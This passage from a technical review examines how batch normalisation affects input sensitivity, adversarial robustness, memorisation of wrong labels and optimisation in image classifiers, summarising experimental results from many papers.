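The researchers also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single setting. True labels, data augmentation, ReLUs (instead of a clipped linear function called the hard sigmoid) and small batches each reduced both the generalisation gap and the Jacobian norm. Transitions followed the same pattern except in the comparison of batch sizes. The paper presents these results as scatter plots without average effect sizes, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size.

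Training on random labels is the extreme case of poor generalisation. A network can memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 images, but its accuracy on new images is no better than chance, so training and test accuracy differ by about 90 percentage points. Memorising the labels also forces the network to give similar images unrelated answers, so we would expect it to be highly sensitive to changes in its input.

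Data augmentation here meant randomly shifting and flipping the training images. Few of the augmented networks reached 100% accuracy on the original images, so Novak and colleagues dropped that requirement and checked instead that augmentation had raised test accuracy. The full-batch comparison is harder to interpret because the optimiser changed along with the batch size. Every network trained on the full batch of 50,000 images used the L-BFGS optimiser.

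### Probabilities and raw outputs

Novak and colleagues report that the Jacobian of the raw outputs, before their conversion to probabilities, predicted test performance less well. Their analysis suggests why. Suppose the network gives an image's correct class the probability p. If the raw outputs are all about equally sensitive, the sensitivity of p is roughly proportional to

√M · p(1 − p)

where M is the average squared gradient of a raw output. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when the network is confident, whether it is right or wrong.

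The table applies this to the earlier example of a two-class network whose outputs double, with each sensitivity relative to its original value.

| | Original outputs | Doubled outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| Sensitivity of the raw outputs | 1 | 2 |
| Sensitivity of the probability | 1 | 0.02 |

Doubling the outputs makes their trajectories twice as long without changing any classification, but it also makes the probability at this image about fifty times less sensitive. Khromov and Singh saw a similar effect in a trained network, where converting the outputs to probabilities greatly reduced their estimate of the Lipschitz constant.

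Raghu and colleagues measured unnormalised trajectory length, which depends on scale in the same way as raw sensitivity. If length were measured on the probabilities instead, a path from a confident "cat" to a confident "ship" would have a length of about 1.4 when the probability moves directly from one class to the other, however large the raw outputs are. The path would be longer only if it passed through other classes or switched back and forth. The 2018 survey is therefore more consistent with batch normalisation limiting unnecessary changes in the prediction than with it limiting raw length.

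The factor p(1 − p) also weakens the survey's evidence about stretching. A network that is confidently right about most test images gets a low Jacobian norm from its confidence alone, which may explain part of the correlation. Novak and colleagues also found that some misclassified images had Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude lower than those of correctly classified images, although the images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified.

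Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, reached the opposite conclusion about which Jacobian to use. In VGG networks and ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, test loss had a correlation of 0.41 with the Jacobian of the raw outputs but only 0.12 with the Jacobian of the probabilities. They point out that when a network is confidently wrong, the Jacobian of its probabilities is small but its loss is high.

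The groups probably disagree because they were predicting different quantities. Dividing all outputs by a constant leaves test accuracy unchanged, but it lowers raw sensitivity and, in an overconfident network, test loss. In small convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST, Forouzesh and colleagues found that the sensitivity of the raw outputs to noise correlated at 0.96 with test loss but −0.76 with classification error, so the more sensitive networks tended to make fewer mistakes. After they rescaled the outputs to correct the networks' confidence, the correlation with error was only 0.09.

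Their noise measure has a further weakness. It averages the change over all the outputs before taking the variance, so it captures only the shift shared by every output, which can't affect the predicted probabilities. The measure is informative only if the rest of the response grows with that shift.

### Sensitivity depends on place and direction

Novak and colleagues also measured the Jacobian norm along ellipses through input space, averaging over 128 training runs of a 20-layer network on MNIST. The norm stayed uniform along random ellipses, which pass nowhere near real digits. On ellipses through three training images, it dropped sharply near each image and was lower between images of the same digit than between images of different digits.

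Some of this drop reflects the network's confidence on images it has memorised. But transitions also became rarer near the training images, which confidence can't explain, so the function does seem to be simpler there.

The measured length therefore depends heavily on the choice of path. Two networks could treat real photographs the same way and still give very different lengths for an arc like the one Raghu and colleagues used, which consists mostly of blended images.

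How much a network stretches a change in its input also depends on the direction of the change. According to *Neural Expansion* (2026), a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input values, typically has only 10 to 15 singular values significantly above zero in the Jacobian of its last hidden layer. If 12 directions were equally sensitive and the rest had no effect, the network would stretch a step in a random direction about a sixteenth as much as a step in one of the 12. A path between two classes must run partly along the sensitive directions, so the network can stretch it a lot while barely reacting to random noise. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) derives conditions under which depth separates the singular values in this way.

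### Growth during training

Later measurements confirm that training usually makes networks more sensitive. Khromov and Singh trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a set of short signals designed as a harder version of MNIST. They tracked the largest Jacobian norm of the networks' raw outputs over the training examples, a lower-bound estimate of their worst-case sensitivity. The norm grew 63-fold with 256 hidden units and 40-fold with 65,536. It also grew when they replaced the usual classification loss with squared error, so the growth isn't only due to a loss that rewards ever larger outputs.

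In slightly deeper networks, sensitivity fell with depth before training and rose with depth afterwards. This resembles the change that Raghu and colleagues saw in trajectory lengths.

Khromov and Singh's ResNet-50, which includes batch normalisation, also became more sensitive to changes in its input. Its average Jacobian norm rose by about a fifth over the last 30 of its 90 passes through ImageNet, growing roughly as the square root of training time. Batch normalisation therefore doesn't stop sensitivity from growing at the raw outputs. It may still slow the growth, but we can't tell from a single network.

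Sensitivity can almost level off during training even without batch normalisation. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, trained convolutional networks and ResNets without batch normalisation or weight decay on CIFAR-10, with a fifth of the training labels wrong. For each training image they computed the largest stretch in any direction, then took the root mean square over the images. This measure of sensitivity started near zero, rose while the network was fitting the data and almost levelled off once the training error reached zero. Networks only just large enough to fit the data took very long to do so, and their sensitivity kept rising.

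Some aspects of the function a network computes become simpler late in training. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) estimated the density of linear regions around data points by counting the units that switch within a small neighbourhood. In several kinds of network, the density fell, rose and then fell again as the boundaries between regions moved away from the training images and towards the boundaries between classes. In a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, accuracy on adversarial images began to improve after about 10,000 steps and nearly matched ordinary test accuracy by 200,000. They report no such delayed improvement with batch normalisation. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reports that stronger weight decay typically lowers this density.

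These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that only batch normalisation can prevent runaway instability, but there are few of them. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review from July 2026, still calls the evolution of Lipschitz continuity during training an open problem.

### Sensitivity and network size

As networks become wider, test error often falls, rises to a peak where the network is just large enough to fit all its training data, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Gamba and colleagues found that sensitivity peaks at about the same width as test error in convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers (image classifiers built on the architecture of language models). Khromov and Singh independently found the same result. The table shows the largest Jacobian norm over the training images in one run of their convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.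 Width is the number of filters in the first layer.

| Width | Largest Jacobian norm |
|---|---|
| 5 | 148 |
| 7 | 634 |
| 10 | 756 |
| 20 | 172 |
| 30 | 124 |
| 40 | 106 |

Both groups measured raw outputs, so raw sensitivity can follow test error when the networks differ only in width and train the same way. It is much less reliable for comparing networks whose outputs differ in scale for other reasons, and normalisation layers could well be one of those reasons.

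Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, found double descent in the average squared Frobenius norm of the raw-output Jacobian on the training data, a quantity closely related to output length. For a function with one input, they show that keeping this kind of quantity small is approximately the same as keeping the arc length of its graph small.

Low sensitivity doesn't guarantee good generalisation, since a network that gives every image the same output has zero sensitivity but is no more accurate than chance. For this reason, label noise doesn't always have the effect that Novak and colleagues observed. As Khromov and Singh shuffled more of the labels, sensitivity rose at first and then fell. They attribute the fall to networks no longer being able to fit the noise. Dherin and colleagues found that their measure fell as they added label noise to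 a ResNet-18. The link between low sensitivity and good generalisation is therefore most meaningful among networks that fit their training data about equally well.

### Correlation and batch normalisation

Novak and colleagues' 2018 survey covered neither convolutional networks nor batch normalisation. Forouzesh and colleagues extended the comparison to convolutional networks and reported that batch normalisation lowers both sensitivity and test loss, but they cautioned that their correlations don't establish a cause.

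The settings that change sensitivity also change other things. Khromov and Singh found much higher sensitivity with Adam, a widely used optimiser, than with plain gradient descent, but Adam had also moved the weights much further during training. Either the sensitivity or the distance moved could affect generalisation. Similarly, if batch normalisation led training to better solutions that happened to be less sensitive, the correlation across networks would look the same as if lower sensitivity had improved generalisation.

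## Networks with and without batch normalisation on perturbed and mislabelled data

In most published comparisons of matched networks, the network with batch normalisation copes worse with perturbed images than the one without. It also fits wrong labels more readily, though it is usually more accurate on clean test images. If batch normalisation improved generalisation by making networks less sensitive, the normalised network should cope better with perturbed images.

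### Random noise and deliberate attacks

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained eight-layer VGG networks with and without batch normalisation on SVHN and CIFAR-10. They also tested pretrained pairs of larger VGG networks on ImageNet. They perturbed the test images with random Gaussian noise or projected gradient descent, the attack that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also used. Given the input ranges in these experiments, the attack could change each pixel value by roughly 4 of 255 brightness levels on SVHN, 2 on CIFAR-10 and less than 1 on ImageNet.

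The table gives accuracy in per cent, first without and then with batch normalisation. On ImageNet, an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's top five predictions.

| | Clean images | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-8, SVHN | 92.6 / 94.5 | 83.6 / 78.1 | 27.1 / 10 |
| VGG-8, CIFAR-10 | 87.9 / 88.7 | 79 / 73 | 52.9 / 35.7 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 90.4 / 91.5 | 60.7 / 65.4 | 32.8 / 22.0 |
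| VGG-19, ImageNet | 90.9 / 91.8 | 64.9 / 68.8 | 34.2 / 24.5 |

The CIFAR-10 pair is especially relevant because both networks used the same learning rate. Batch normalisation raised test accuracy by 0.8 points and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy by 1.1 points. The normalised network's training accuracy was therefore, if anything, slightly lower, so a better fit to the training data doesn't explain its higher test accuracy. This looks like a regularising effect, even though the normalised network was less stable under both noise and attack.

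A single batch normalisation layer can be enough to make a network less robust. In a fully connected network with two hidden layers, trained on MNIST, adding one left accuracy on clean images at about 98% but cut it from 93.0% to 76.6% under noise and from 66.7% to 22.9% under attack. Weight decay, which is also a regulariser, had the opposite effect. On MNIST images enlarged to twice their width, it raised the unnormalised network's accuracy under attack from 53.2% to 87.9%, while lowering accuracy on clean images by about half a percentage point.

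The harm also depends on the kind of disturbance. Batch normalisation raised the error of two VGG networks by about 2 points, averaged over 19 common corruptions of CIFAR-10 images. Most of this increase came from the noise corruptions, and batch normalisation made little difference on many of the others. This is close to Dauphin and Cubuk's finding that networks with and without batch normalisation were equally accurate on corrupted images.

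### Average and worst-case sensitivity

On ImageNet, batch normalisation made VGG-16 4.7 points more accurate under random noise but 10.9 points less accurate under adversarial attack. Both results can hold because random noise shifts the input in a typical direction, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one.

Suppose one network stretches small steps by a factor of 3 in each of four perpendicular directions, while another stretches them by 5, 1, 1 and 1. The squared stretch, averaged over all directions, is 9 for the first network and 7 for the second. The second is less sensitive on average but more sensitive in the worst case, where it stretches a step by a factor of 5 rather than 3.

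The direction of a perturbation matters a great deal in real networks too. The random noise vector in the ImageNet test was about 50 times as long as the largest permitted attack, but it did much less damage. This difference is consistent with the worst-case theorem of Soleymani and colleagues, which concerns specially constructed pairs of inputs rather than random ones.

These results don't show that batch normalisation lowers average sensitivity in general. It made the smaller networks less accurate under random noise, and among the ImageNet pairs it clearly helped only VGG-16 and VGG-19. Accuracy under noise is also an indirect measure of stretching, because a network that stretches its inputs more can still keep the right answer if it initially scores the correct class further above the others.

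The attack results may also be misleading, because projected gradient descent follows the network's own gradients, and a network with unhelpful gradients can seem more robust than it is. To check, Galloway and colleagues made adversarial images with one network and tested them on others. They concluded that the results agreed with the direct attacks, but their figures are less clear. When the images came from an unnormalised VGG-11, an unnormalised VGG-13 classified 37.8% correctly and a normalised one 42.9%. When they came from a normalised VGG-11, the unnormalised VGG-13 did better, with 58.2% against 45.0%. Attacks seem to transfer best between networks of the same kind, so this test doesn't settle which kind is more robust.

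### Other normalisation layers and fragile features

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, found the same pattern with two attack methods. In a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, batch normalisation raised clean accuracy from 92.2% to 95.6%, but lowered accuracy from 49.3% to 36.4% when projected gradient descent could change each pixel by one brightness level. On ImageNet, it raised the same architecture's clean accuracy by 4.9 points, but lowered accuracy from 28.0% to 19.5% under an attack that limited the total Euclidean length of the perturbation.

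They also tried layer, instance and group normalisation, which calculate their statistics from each image separately. The table shows the ResNet-50's percentage accuracy on ImageNet under the attack that limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

| | Clean images | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 71.6 | 28.0 |
| Batch normalisation | 76.5 | 19.5 |
| Layer normalisation | 71.1 | 17.4 |
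| Instance normalisation | 68.0 | 13.7 |
| Group normalisation | 74.7 | 20.3 |

Every method made the network easier to attack, including the two that lowered clean accuracy, so the vulnerability is not simply a side effect of higher accuracy. It also can't come only from mixing examples in a batch or from out-of-date running statistics. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) proposes a modified normalisation layer because adversarial images disturb the estimation of batch statistics. This disturbance may make batch-normalised networks more vulnerable, but it can't explain the vulnerability with the other three methods.

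Benz and colleagues suggest that normalisation helps networks learn non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class but that a small change to the image can reverse. A faint texture might help distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary photographs, but an attacker could easily alter it. Using more of these patterns would raise both accuracy on clean images and vulnerability to attack. If this is right, at least some of batch normalisation's accuracy gain comes from responding to small details that an unnormalised network ignores.

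### Training on adversarial images

In adversarial training, the network learns from images that an attacker has altered. In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained ResNets on ImageNet with equal weight on clean and adversarial images, allowing changes of up to 8 brightness levels. A ResNet-50 with batch normalisation reached 59.3% accuracy on clean images and 13.6% on images attacked using projected gradient descent. Their version without it reached 74.1% and 22.5%. In a ResNet-26, removing the layers raised clean accuracy from 52.7% to 70.1% but raised accuracy under attack only from 10.6% to 12.2%.

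The networks in each pair differ in more than batch normalisation, because the unnormalised ones also standardised their weights throughout training, subtracting each row's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing a conflict between clean and adversarial images, which produce different means and variances inside the network, while a batch normalisation layer has only one set of running statistics for both.

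Sridhar, Sitawarin and Wagner (2021) provide evidence for that interpretation in *Mitigating Adversarial Training Instability with Batch Normalization*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, allowing changes of up to 16 brightness levels. The table gives percentage accuracy, first without batch normalisation and then with it. AutoAttack is a stronger combination of attacks.

| | Clean images | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
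|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images only | 55.8 / 66.4 | 29.8 / 34.0 | 21.3 / 24.3 |
| Clean and adversarial images | 81.1 / 51.3 | 24.4 / 23.7 | 16.5 / 12.5 |

When training used only adversarial images, batch normalisation improved both clean accuracy and robustness. The harm appeared when training also included clean images. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reports that using separate batch normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images, or replacing the layers with group normalisation, avoids this harm.

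Batch normalisation doesn't make every trained network fragile. Sridhar and colleagues found that it made adversarial training, which aims for robustness, smoother and more stable, and that the network became more robust. Ordinary training doesn't have that aim, so the same help with optimisation may make a network more accurate but more fragile.

Zeise and Vlaar, in *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), used adversarial training on only part of the network to study how different ways of training the normalisation layers affect robustness. These layers typically contain less than 0.2% of a model's trainable parameters (Vlaar, 2025). The work concerns how to train the layers, so it isn't evidence that adding them makes a network more sensitive. *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training* (Walter, Stutz and Schiele, 2022) reports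 that, on CIFAR-10, adversarially fine-tuning only the normalisation layers of a trained network could make it moderately robust, but training only those layers from random starting weights could not. The layers' scales and shifts seem able to change how much a network relies on fragile features it has already learned.

### Fitting wrong labels

In *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026) compared networks with and without batch normalisation on examples that the networks could fit only by memorising them. They trained LeNet (a small convolutional network), DenseNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In each training set they changed between 5% and 30% of the labels at random. They switched off data augmentation and dropout, trained for 200 epochs and repeated each experiment five times.

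Networks with batch normalisation fitted the wrong labels better on every dataset and at every share of wrong labels. For ResNet-50 on MNIST, the gap ranged from 3 to 29 points. The gap was about 3 points when Doan and colleagues inserted images from another dataset into CIFAR-10 instead of changing labels. At ten times the learning rate, the unnormalised network fitted wrong labels less well in 18 of 20 cases.

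Some of this difference probably reflects training speed, since the loss on wrong labels fell much faster with batch normalisation. Doan and colleagues therefore also compared networks at the same number of training steps, the same test loss and the same accuracy. Matching test loss or accuracy is a better control than matching steps, because a network that learns faster is still ahead after the same number of steps. The normalised networks still tended to memorise more.

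Two further tests examined the influence of individual examples. In the leave-one-out test, Doan and colleagues trained networks on different subsets of the data and measured how much the prediction for a mislabelled image depended on whether that image was in the subset. This influence was consistently high with batch normalisation and varied more without it.

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to tell whether an image belonged to the training set. This attack compares the target network with 32 similar networks, some trained with the image and some without it. The attack's score is the chance that it ranks a random training image above a random outside image, so guessing scores 50%. Batch normalisation raised the score by about 5 points on CIFAR-10 with changed labels. The increase was at least 3 points when 1% of the images were atypical, at least 4 when 5% were, and at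 least 1 on unmodified CIFAR-10. The gap remained when the networks being compared had similar clean accuracy.

As with adversarial attacks, layer, instance and group normalisation had the same effect as batch normalisation in ResNets. In a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the labels wrong, removing layer normalisation cut the fit to the wrong labels from nearly 100% to 21%. But a drop that large may mean the network had trouble training at all.

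### Why an outlier's margin grows faster

Doan and colleagues explain the memorisation with a model of one channel. An example x produces the signal h = w · x + b, and the output is ah + c. The label is +1 or −1, and the margin m is the label times the output, which is positive when the prediction is correct. Suppose the network has already fitted every example in the batch except one outlier, x\*.

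A training step moves the weights w along x\* by an amount proportional to a, because a determines how strongly the output responds to h. The output then responds to the new h, again in proportion to a. The outlier's margin therefore grows by

η · 1/(1 + eᵐ) · a² · ‖x\*‖²

where η is the learning rate. A normalisation layer between h and the output changes the slope from a to aγ/σ. Since the slope acts twice, the growth is multiplied by

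(γ/σ)² · κ²

The geometric factor κ accounts for the fact that the outlier also affects the batch mean and variance. If the outlier's input is at right angles to the others, and their own contribution is small, then

κ ≈ 1 − (1 + t²)/B

where B is the batch size and t is the outlier's distance from the batch mean in standard deviations. For an outlier five standard deviations away in a batch of 256, κ is about 0.9. If γ/σ is 2, its margin grows about 3.2 times as fast as it would without the layer.

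The model also explains why γ/σ might rise. Examples the network has already fitted barely affect γ, whereas an unfitted outlier pushes it in proportion to t. This push increases γ once the channel's response points towards the outlier's label. σ changes little because the outlier supplies only about 10% of the batch variance. The larger γ then speeds up fitting the outlier, although fitting becomes very slow as the outlier's margin grows. In LeNet, Doan and colleagues measured γ/σ ratios well above 1 in every normalisation layer.

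This ratio is also the factor by which the layer stretches a path once its statistics are fixed. The LeNet layers therefore lengthened paths, whereas those in Raghu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network shortened them after the first few hundred steps. But we can infer little about the whole network from either result, because doubling the weights before a normalisation layer halves γ/σ and divides the predicted speed-up by four without changing the function the network computes. Doan and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on scale and rely instead on comparisons between networks with matching starting weights and on the ratio's tendency to rise with the share of wrong labels.

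The formula applies whether the outlier's label is right or wrong, so the layer would also speed up the fitting of rare, correctly labelled examples. Learning such examples can help on similar test images, which is one way batch normalisation could increase memorisation and still improve test accuracy. In Doan and colleagues' experiments, the normalised networks were more accurate on clean test images, but this advantage was smaller than their advantage in fitting wrong labels.

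### Limiting γ/σ

To reduce memorisation, Doan and colleagues added a penalty on the ratio and trained on

α · classification loss + (1 − α) · Σ log((γ/σ)²)

where α sets the balance between the two terms. With this penalty, the fit to wrong labels in LeNet fell from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the correctly labelled examples stayed close to 100%. A fit far below chance suggests that the network was giving many mislabelled images their true classes. The penalty also protected against membership inference better than removing batch normalisation did.

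The result shows that a network can keep its normalisation layers without memorising wrong labels. It is weaker evidence that reduced stretching was the reason. Because the ratio depends on scale, training can lower the penalty just by enlarging the weights before a normalisation layer. A training step of a given size also changes the direction of larger weights less, so learning slows down. Networks tend to fit wrong labels later than correct ones, so slower learning alone might prevent much of the memorisation. Measuring path lengths at the output, with and without the penalty, would help separate these explanations.

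A better optimiser would be expected to memorise wrong labels more readily, whereas a typical regulariser makes arbitrary labels harder to fit. However, the two descriptions apply to different data. A network can memorise a few wrong labels and still classify most new images better, particularly if each wrong label changes its predictions only in a small region.

### Path lengths in matched pairs

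None of these studies measures average trajectory length in networks with and without batch normalisation. Accuracy under attack depends on how far an image is from the nearest one the network misclassifies, whereas trajectory length is the total distance the output moves as the input follows a chosen path. A network that is easily fooled could still have short trajectories between most pairs of images.

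Galloway and colleagues plotted the signals of MNIST digits in a two-unit hidden layer of fully connected networks, with and without normalisation layers before it. With normalisation, the groups of digits were larger and farther apart. A path between two digits can't be shorter than the straight line between their signals, so this indirectly suggests longer paths between classes in that layer. But these distances, like all hidden-layer lengths, depend on the layer's scale.

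Benz and colleagues measured how much adding a little random noise to an image changes the direction of the loss gradient. In ordinary training, the direction changed more with batch normalisation, so the loss was further from linear around real images. Networks with batch normalisation may therefore bend paths more, but the measure doesn't give the length of those paths because it ignores the size of the gradient.

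Wang and colleagues came closest to measuring a path at the output. They followed the straight line from each image to an adversarial version of it and measured the distance over which the original class's probability lead was between 0 and 0.75. The average distance was 31.5 without batch normalisation and 17.5 with it, so the prediction changed more gradually without it. But the networks were adversarially trained and had the mixed-batch problem, and the lines ran in directions chosen to change the prediction.

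Novak and colleagues found that networks trained on random labels were more sensitive around test images, so batch normalisation might lengthen paths near memorised mislabelled images even if it shortened them elsewhere. Measuring paths that pass close to mislabelled training images separately from paths between ordinary test images would show whether it does.

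## Optimisation experiments on covariate shift, smoothness and learning rate

According to *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025), the dominant view is that batch normalisation helps mainly by making networks easier to train. This would explain faster training, but it would explain higher test accuracy only if easier training also leads to solutions that generalise better.

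### Adding covariate shift back

Internal covariate shift, the original version of this view, is still in textbooks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the later layers of an unnormalised network as "constantly chasing a moving target" while the earlier layers change.

Santurkar and colleagues tested whether batch normalisation helps training by reducing covariate shift. They trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10 without normalisation, with batch normalisation, and with batch normalisation followed by random noise. They drew a new mean and variance for the noise in each channel at every training step, which made the distribution of each layer's inputs less stable than in the unnormalised network. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the ordinary normalised one, and much better than the unnormalised one.

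The same noise stopped the unnormalised network from training. Shifting inputs can therefore do harm when nothing corrects them, whereas in the batch-normalised network the next normalisation layer could remove part of each shift. The experiment is good evidence that batch normalisation doesn't need stable layer inputs to work, but it doesn't show that unstable inputs are harmless in other networks.

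Santurkar and colleagues also tried a broader definition of covariate shift, based on how much a layer's learning task changes when earlier layers update. For each layer, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights, updated only the earlier layers, and computed the gradient again on the same batch. They defined the shift as the length of the difference between the two gradients, and also measured the angle between them.

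By this definition, networks with batch normalisation had as much covariate shift as those without it, or more. The difference was largest in a 25-layer linear network, where the two gradients were nearly identical without normalisation and almost unrelated with it. The normalised network still trained far better. A network whose early layers barely change will show little shift, so low shift can mean that the network is learning slowly.

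Santurkar and colleagues also replaced the standard deviation with other measures of a channel's size, such as its average absolute value. The distributions of the layers' inputs then shifted more than in an unnormalised network, but training went about as well as with batch normalisation.

### The theorem on gradient size

Santurkar and colleagues argue that batch normalisation instead makes the loss smoother, so that each gradient remains a good guide over a longer step. Their Theorem 4.1 compares a network with the same network after inserting one normalisation layer. Let y be one channel's values over a batch of m examples, g the gradient of the loss with respect to y in the original network, and ĝ the corresponding gradient with the layer in place. With ŷ for the normalised values, the theorem is

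‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · [ ‖g‖² − (Σ gᵢ)²/m − (Σ gᵢŷᵢ)²/m ]

The first subtraction removes the part of the gradient that would shift all the values together, and the second removes the part that would spread them out or squeeze them together around their mean. Normalisation cancels both changes, so neither can affect the loss.

If g is (2, 0, 2, 0) for the batch in the earlier worked example, with normalised values −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4, the squared length of g is 8. The first subtraction is 4 and the second is 1.44, which leaves 2.56. If γ is 1 and σ is 5, the bound on the squared gradient is about 0.10. If γ/σ is 2, the bound is 10.24, more than the original 8.

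The theorem holds γ and β constant and makes no assumption about the size of γ/σ. If this ratio is at most 1, the theorem guarantees that the gradient won't grow. If it is above 1, the gradient grows unless the subtractions offset the larger factor. Santurkar and colleagues say that σ tends to be large in practice, which would make the ratio small. But Doan and colleagues report ratios above 1 across a wide range of trained models, and the ratio is also above 1 at initialisation in the deeper layers of a wide, fully connected ReLU network.

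The subtractions remove two directions out of m, so with a batch of 128 values they reduce the squared length of a randomly directed gradient by only about 1.6% on average. They matter more when the gradients for different examples point the same way, as Bjorck and colleagues found in an unnormalised network at the start of training.

The comparison also assumes that the gradient arriving from the later layers is the same in both networks. This is exact when γ = σ and β = μ, because the layer then leaves its input unchanged. In that case the factor γ²/σ² is 1, and only the subtractions are left.

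Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, object that analysing one layer can't establish that the whole network's loss is smoother, because it ignores how layers interact. The exploding gradients that Yang and colleagues derived illustrate the problem, because in large batches the subtractions are too small to offset the growth at each layer.

Santurkar and colleagues also stated a lemma that batch normalisation brings the starting weights closer to an optimum. Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, disproved it with a single linear unit and three training examples. They started the unit at weights (1, 3), the best weights without normalisation. The lemma implies that these weights are also optimal with normalisation, but the gradient of the normalised loss isn't zero there. The paper's title is broader than this result, because batch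 normalisation can still help at the start in other ways, such as by keeping signals at a workable size.

### Sharpness follows the learning rate

Santurkar and colleagues supported their theory with measurements along the path that the weights followed in training. From the current weights w, they moved to a nearby point w′ in the direction of the gradient step and computed

‖∇L(w) − ∇L(w′)‖ / ‖w − w′‖

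where L is the training loss. The largest value over a range of distances is their "effective smoothness", and a smaller value means a smoother loss. They report better values with batch normalisation. Early in training, the gradient itself changed by almost two orders of magnitude less along the step.

Later work cast doubt on the claim that batch normalisation keeps the loss smoother during training, because learning rate is linked to sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. For a single weight w with loss ½aw², the sharpness is a, and a gradient descent step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηa)w. If a is above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, and at a = 25 each step multiplies w by −1.5.

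In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that training usually doesn't break down when the sharpness reaches 2/η, as one might expect it to. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from all the training data. The sharpness rose to about 2/η and hovered there, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods. When they lowered the learning rate, the sharpness rose to the new limit.

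The same happened in convolutional networks with batch normalisation, although at very small learning rates Cohen and colleagues had to measure sharpness between successive steps to see it. So at any reasonable learning rate, networks with and without batch normalisation ended up at about the same sharpness.

Cohen and colleagues also re-examined the effective smoothness results. In the original plot for VGG networks, the values with and without batch normalisation both hovered around 20, which is 2/η for the learning rate η = 0.1. The values were steadier with normalisation, but not lower. In the deep linear networks, Santurkar and colleagues had found a large difference by measuring over a distance 30 times the length of the actual training step. Over the actual step, Cohen and colleagues measured about 2/η both with and without normalisation.

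The loss at 30 times the training step doesn't affect training at the current learning rate. It does matter for larger steps, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that it may explain why normalised networks tolerate them. So the smoothing seems real in the sense that more learning rates work. But when training uses a larger rate, the sharpness adapts to that rate.

Networks with equal sharpness can still train at different speeds. Cohen and colleagues trained two VGG networks on CIFAR-10 using full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.16. The network with batch normalisation reached 99% training accuracy in 329 steps, while the one without it reached 37.1% in 355 steps. Something other than the learning rate must therefore contribute to the faster training.

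### Measurements of the loss's second derivatives

Yao and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss in residual networks of different depths, using the largest eigenvalue and the trace. The trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, reflects curvature averaged over all directions. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 at several learning rates and analysed the best result.

Removing batch normalisation from a 20-layer network made the loss flatter but reduced test accuracy from 92.0% to 87.3%. At the end of training, the largest eigenvalue was about 100 without batch normalisation and 150 with it.

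In deeper networks, removing batch normalisation made the loss sharper. With 32 layers, the trace was about 10,000 without normalisation and 2,000 with it. But the unnormalised network reached only 66.6% test accuracy, compared with 92.1% for the normalised one. With 38 layers, the accuracies were 53.7% and 92.4%. Yao and colleagues describe the unnormalised networks' solutions as having high training loss, so the greater sharpness could be a consequence of poor training rather than its cause.

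Scale invariance also makes it harder to compare the sharpness of the loss between networks with and without batch normalisation. Doubling the weights before a normalisation layer leaves the function unchanged but divides the loss's second derivatives with respect to those weights by four. A difference in sharpness can therefore partly reflect the size of the weights.

### Why normalised networks tolerate larger steps

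Ioffe and Szegedy suggested in 2015 that batch normalisation permits larger learning rates by stopping small changes to the weights from growing as they pass through the network. Bjorck and colleagues examined this in a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. With batch normalisation, the network trained in 165 epochs (passes through the training data) at an initial learning rate of 0.1. Without it, they had to lower the rate to 0.0001, and training took about 2,400 epochs.

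When a training step that made the unnormalised network fail was applied gradually, the means and variances of the signals in the later layers became orders of magnitude larger than in the earlier ones, and the loss exploded. With batch normalisation, a step of any size leaves each normalised channel with a controlled mean and variance, so this growth can't build up from layer to layer.

Before training began, the means and variances of the unnormalised network's activations grew almost exponentially with depth, and its largest outputs reached about 100. The network assigned nearly every image to the same class, so the gradients for different images mostly had the same sign and added up. In a middle layer, they were almost 100 times as large as in the normalised network. Much of the early training went into correcting this bias towards one class, which did not depend on the images' content.

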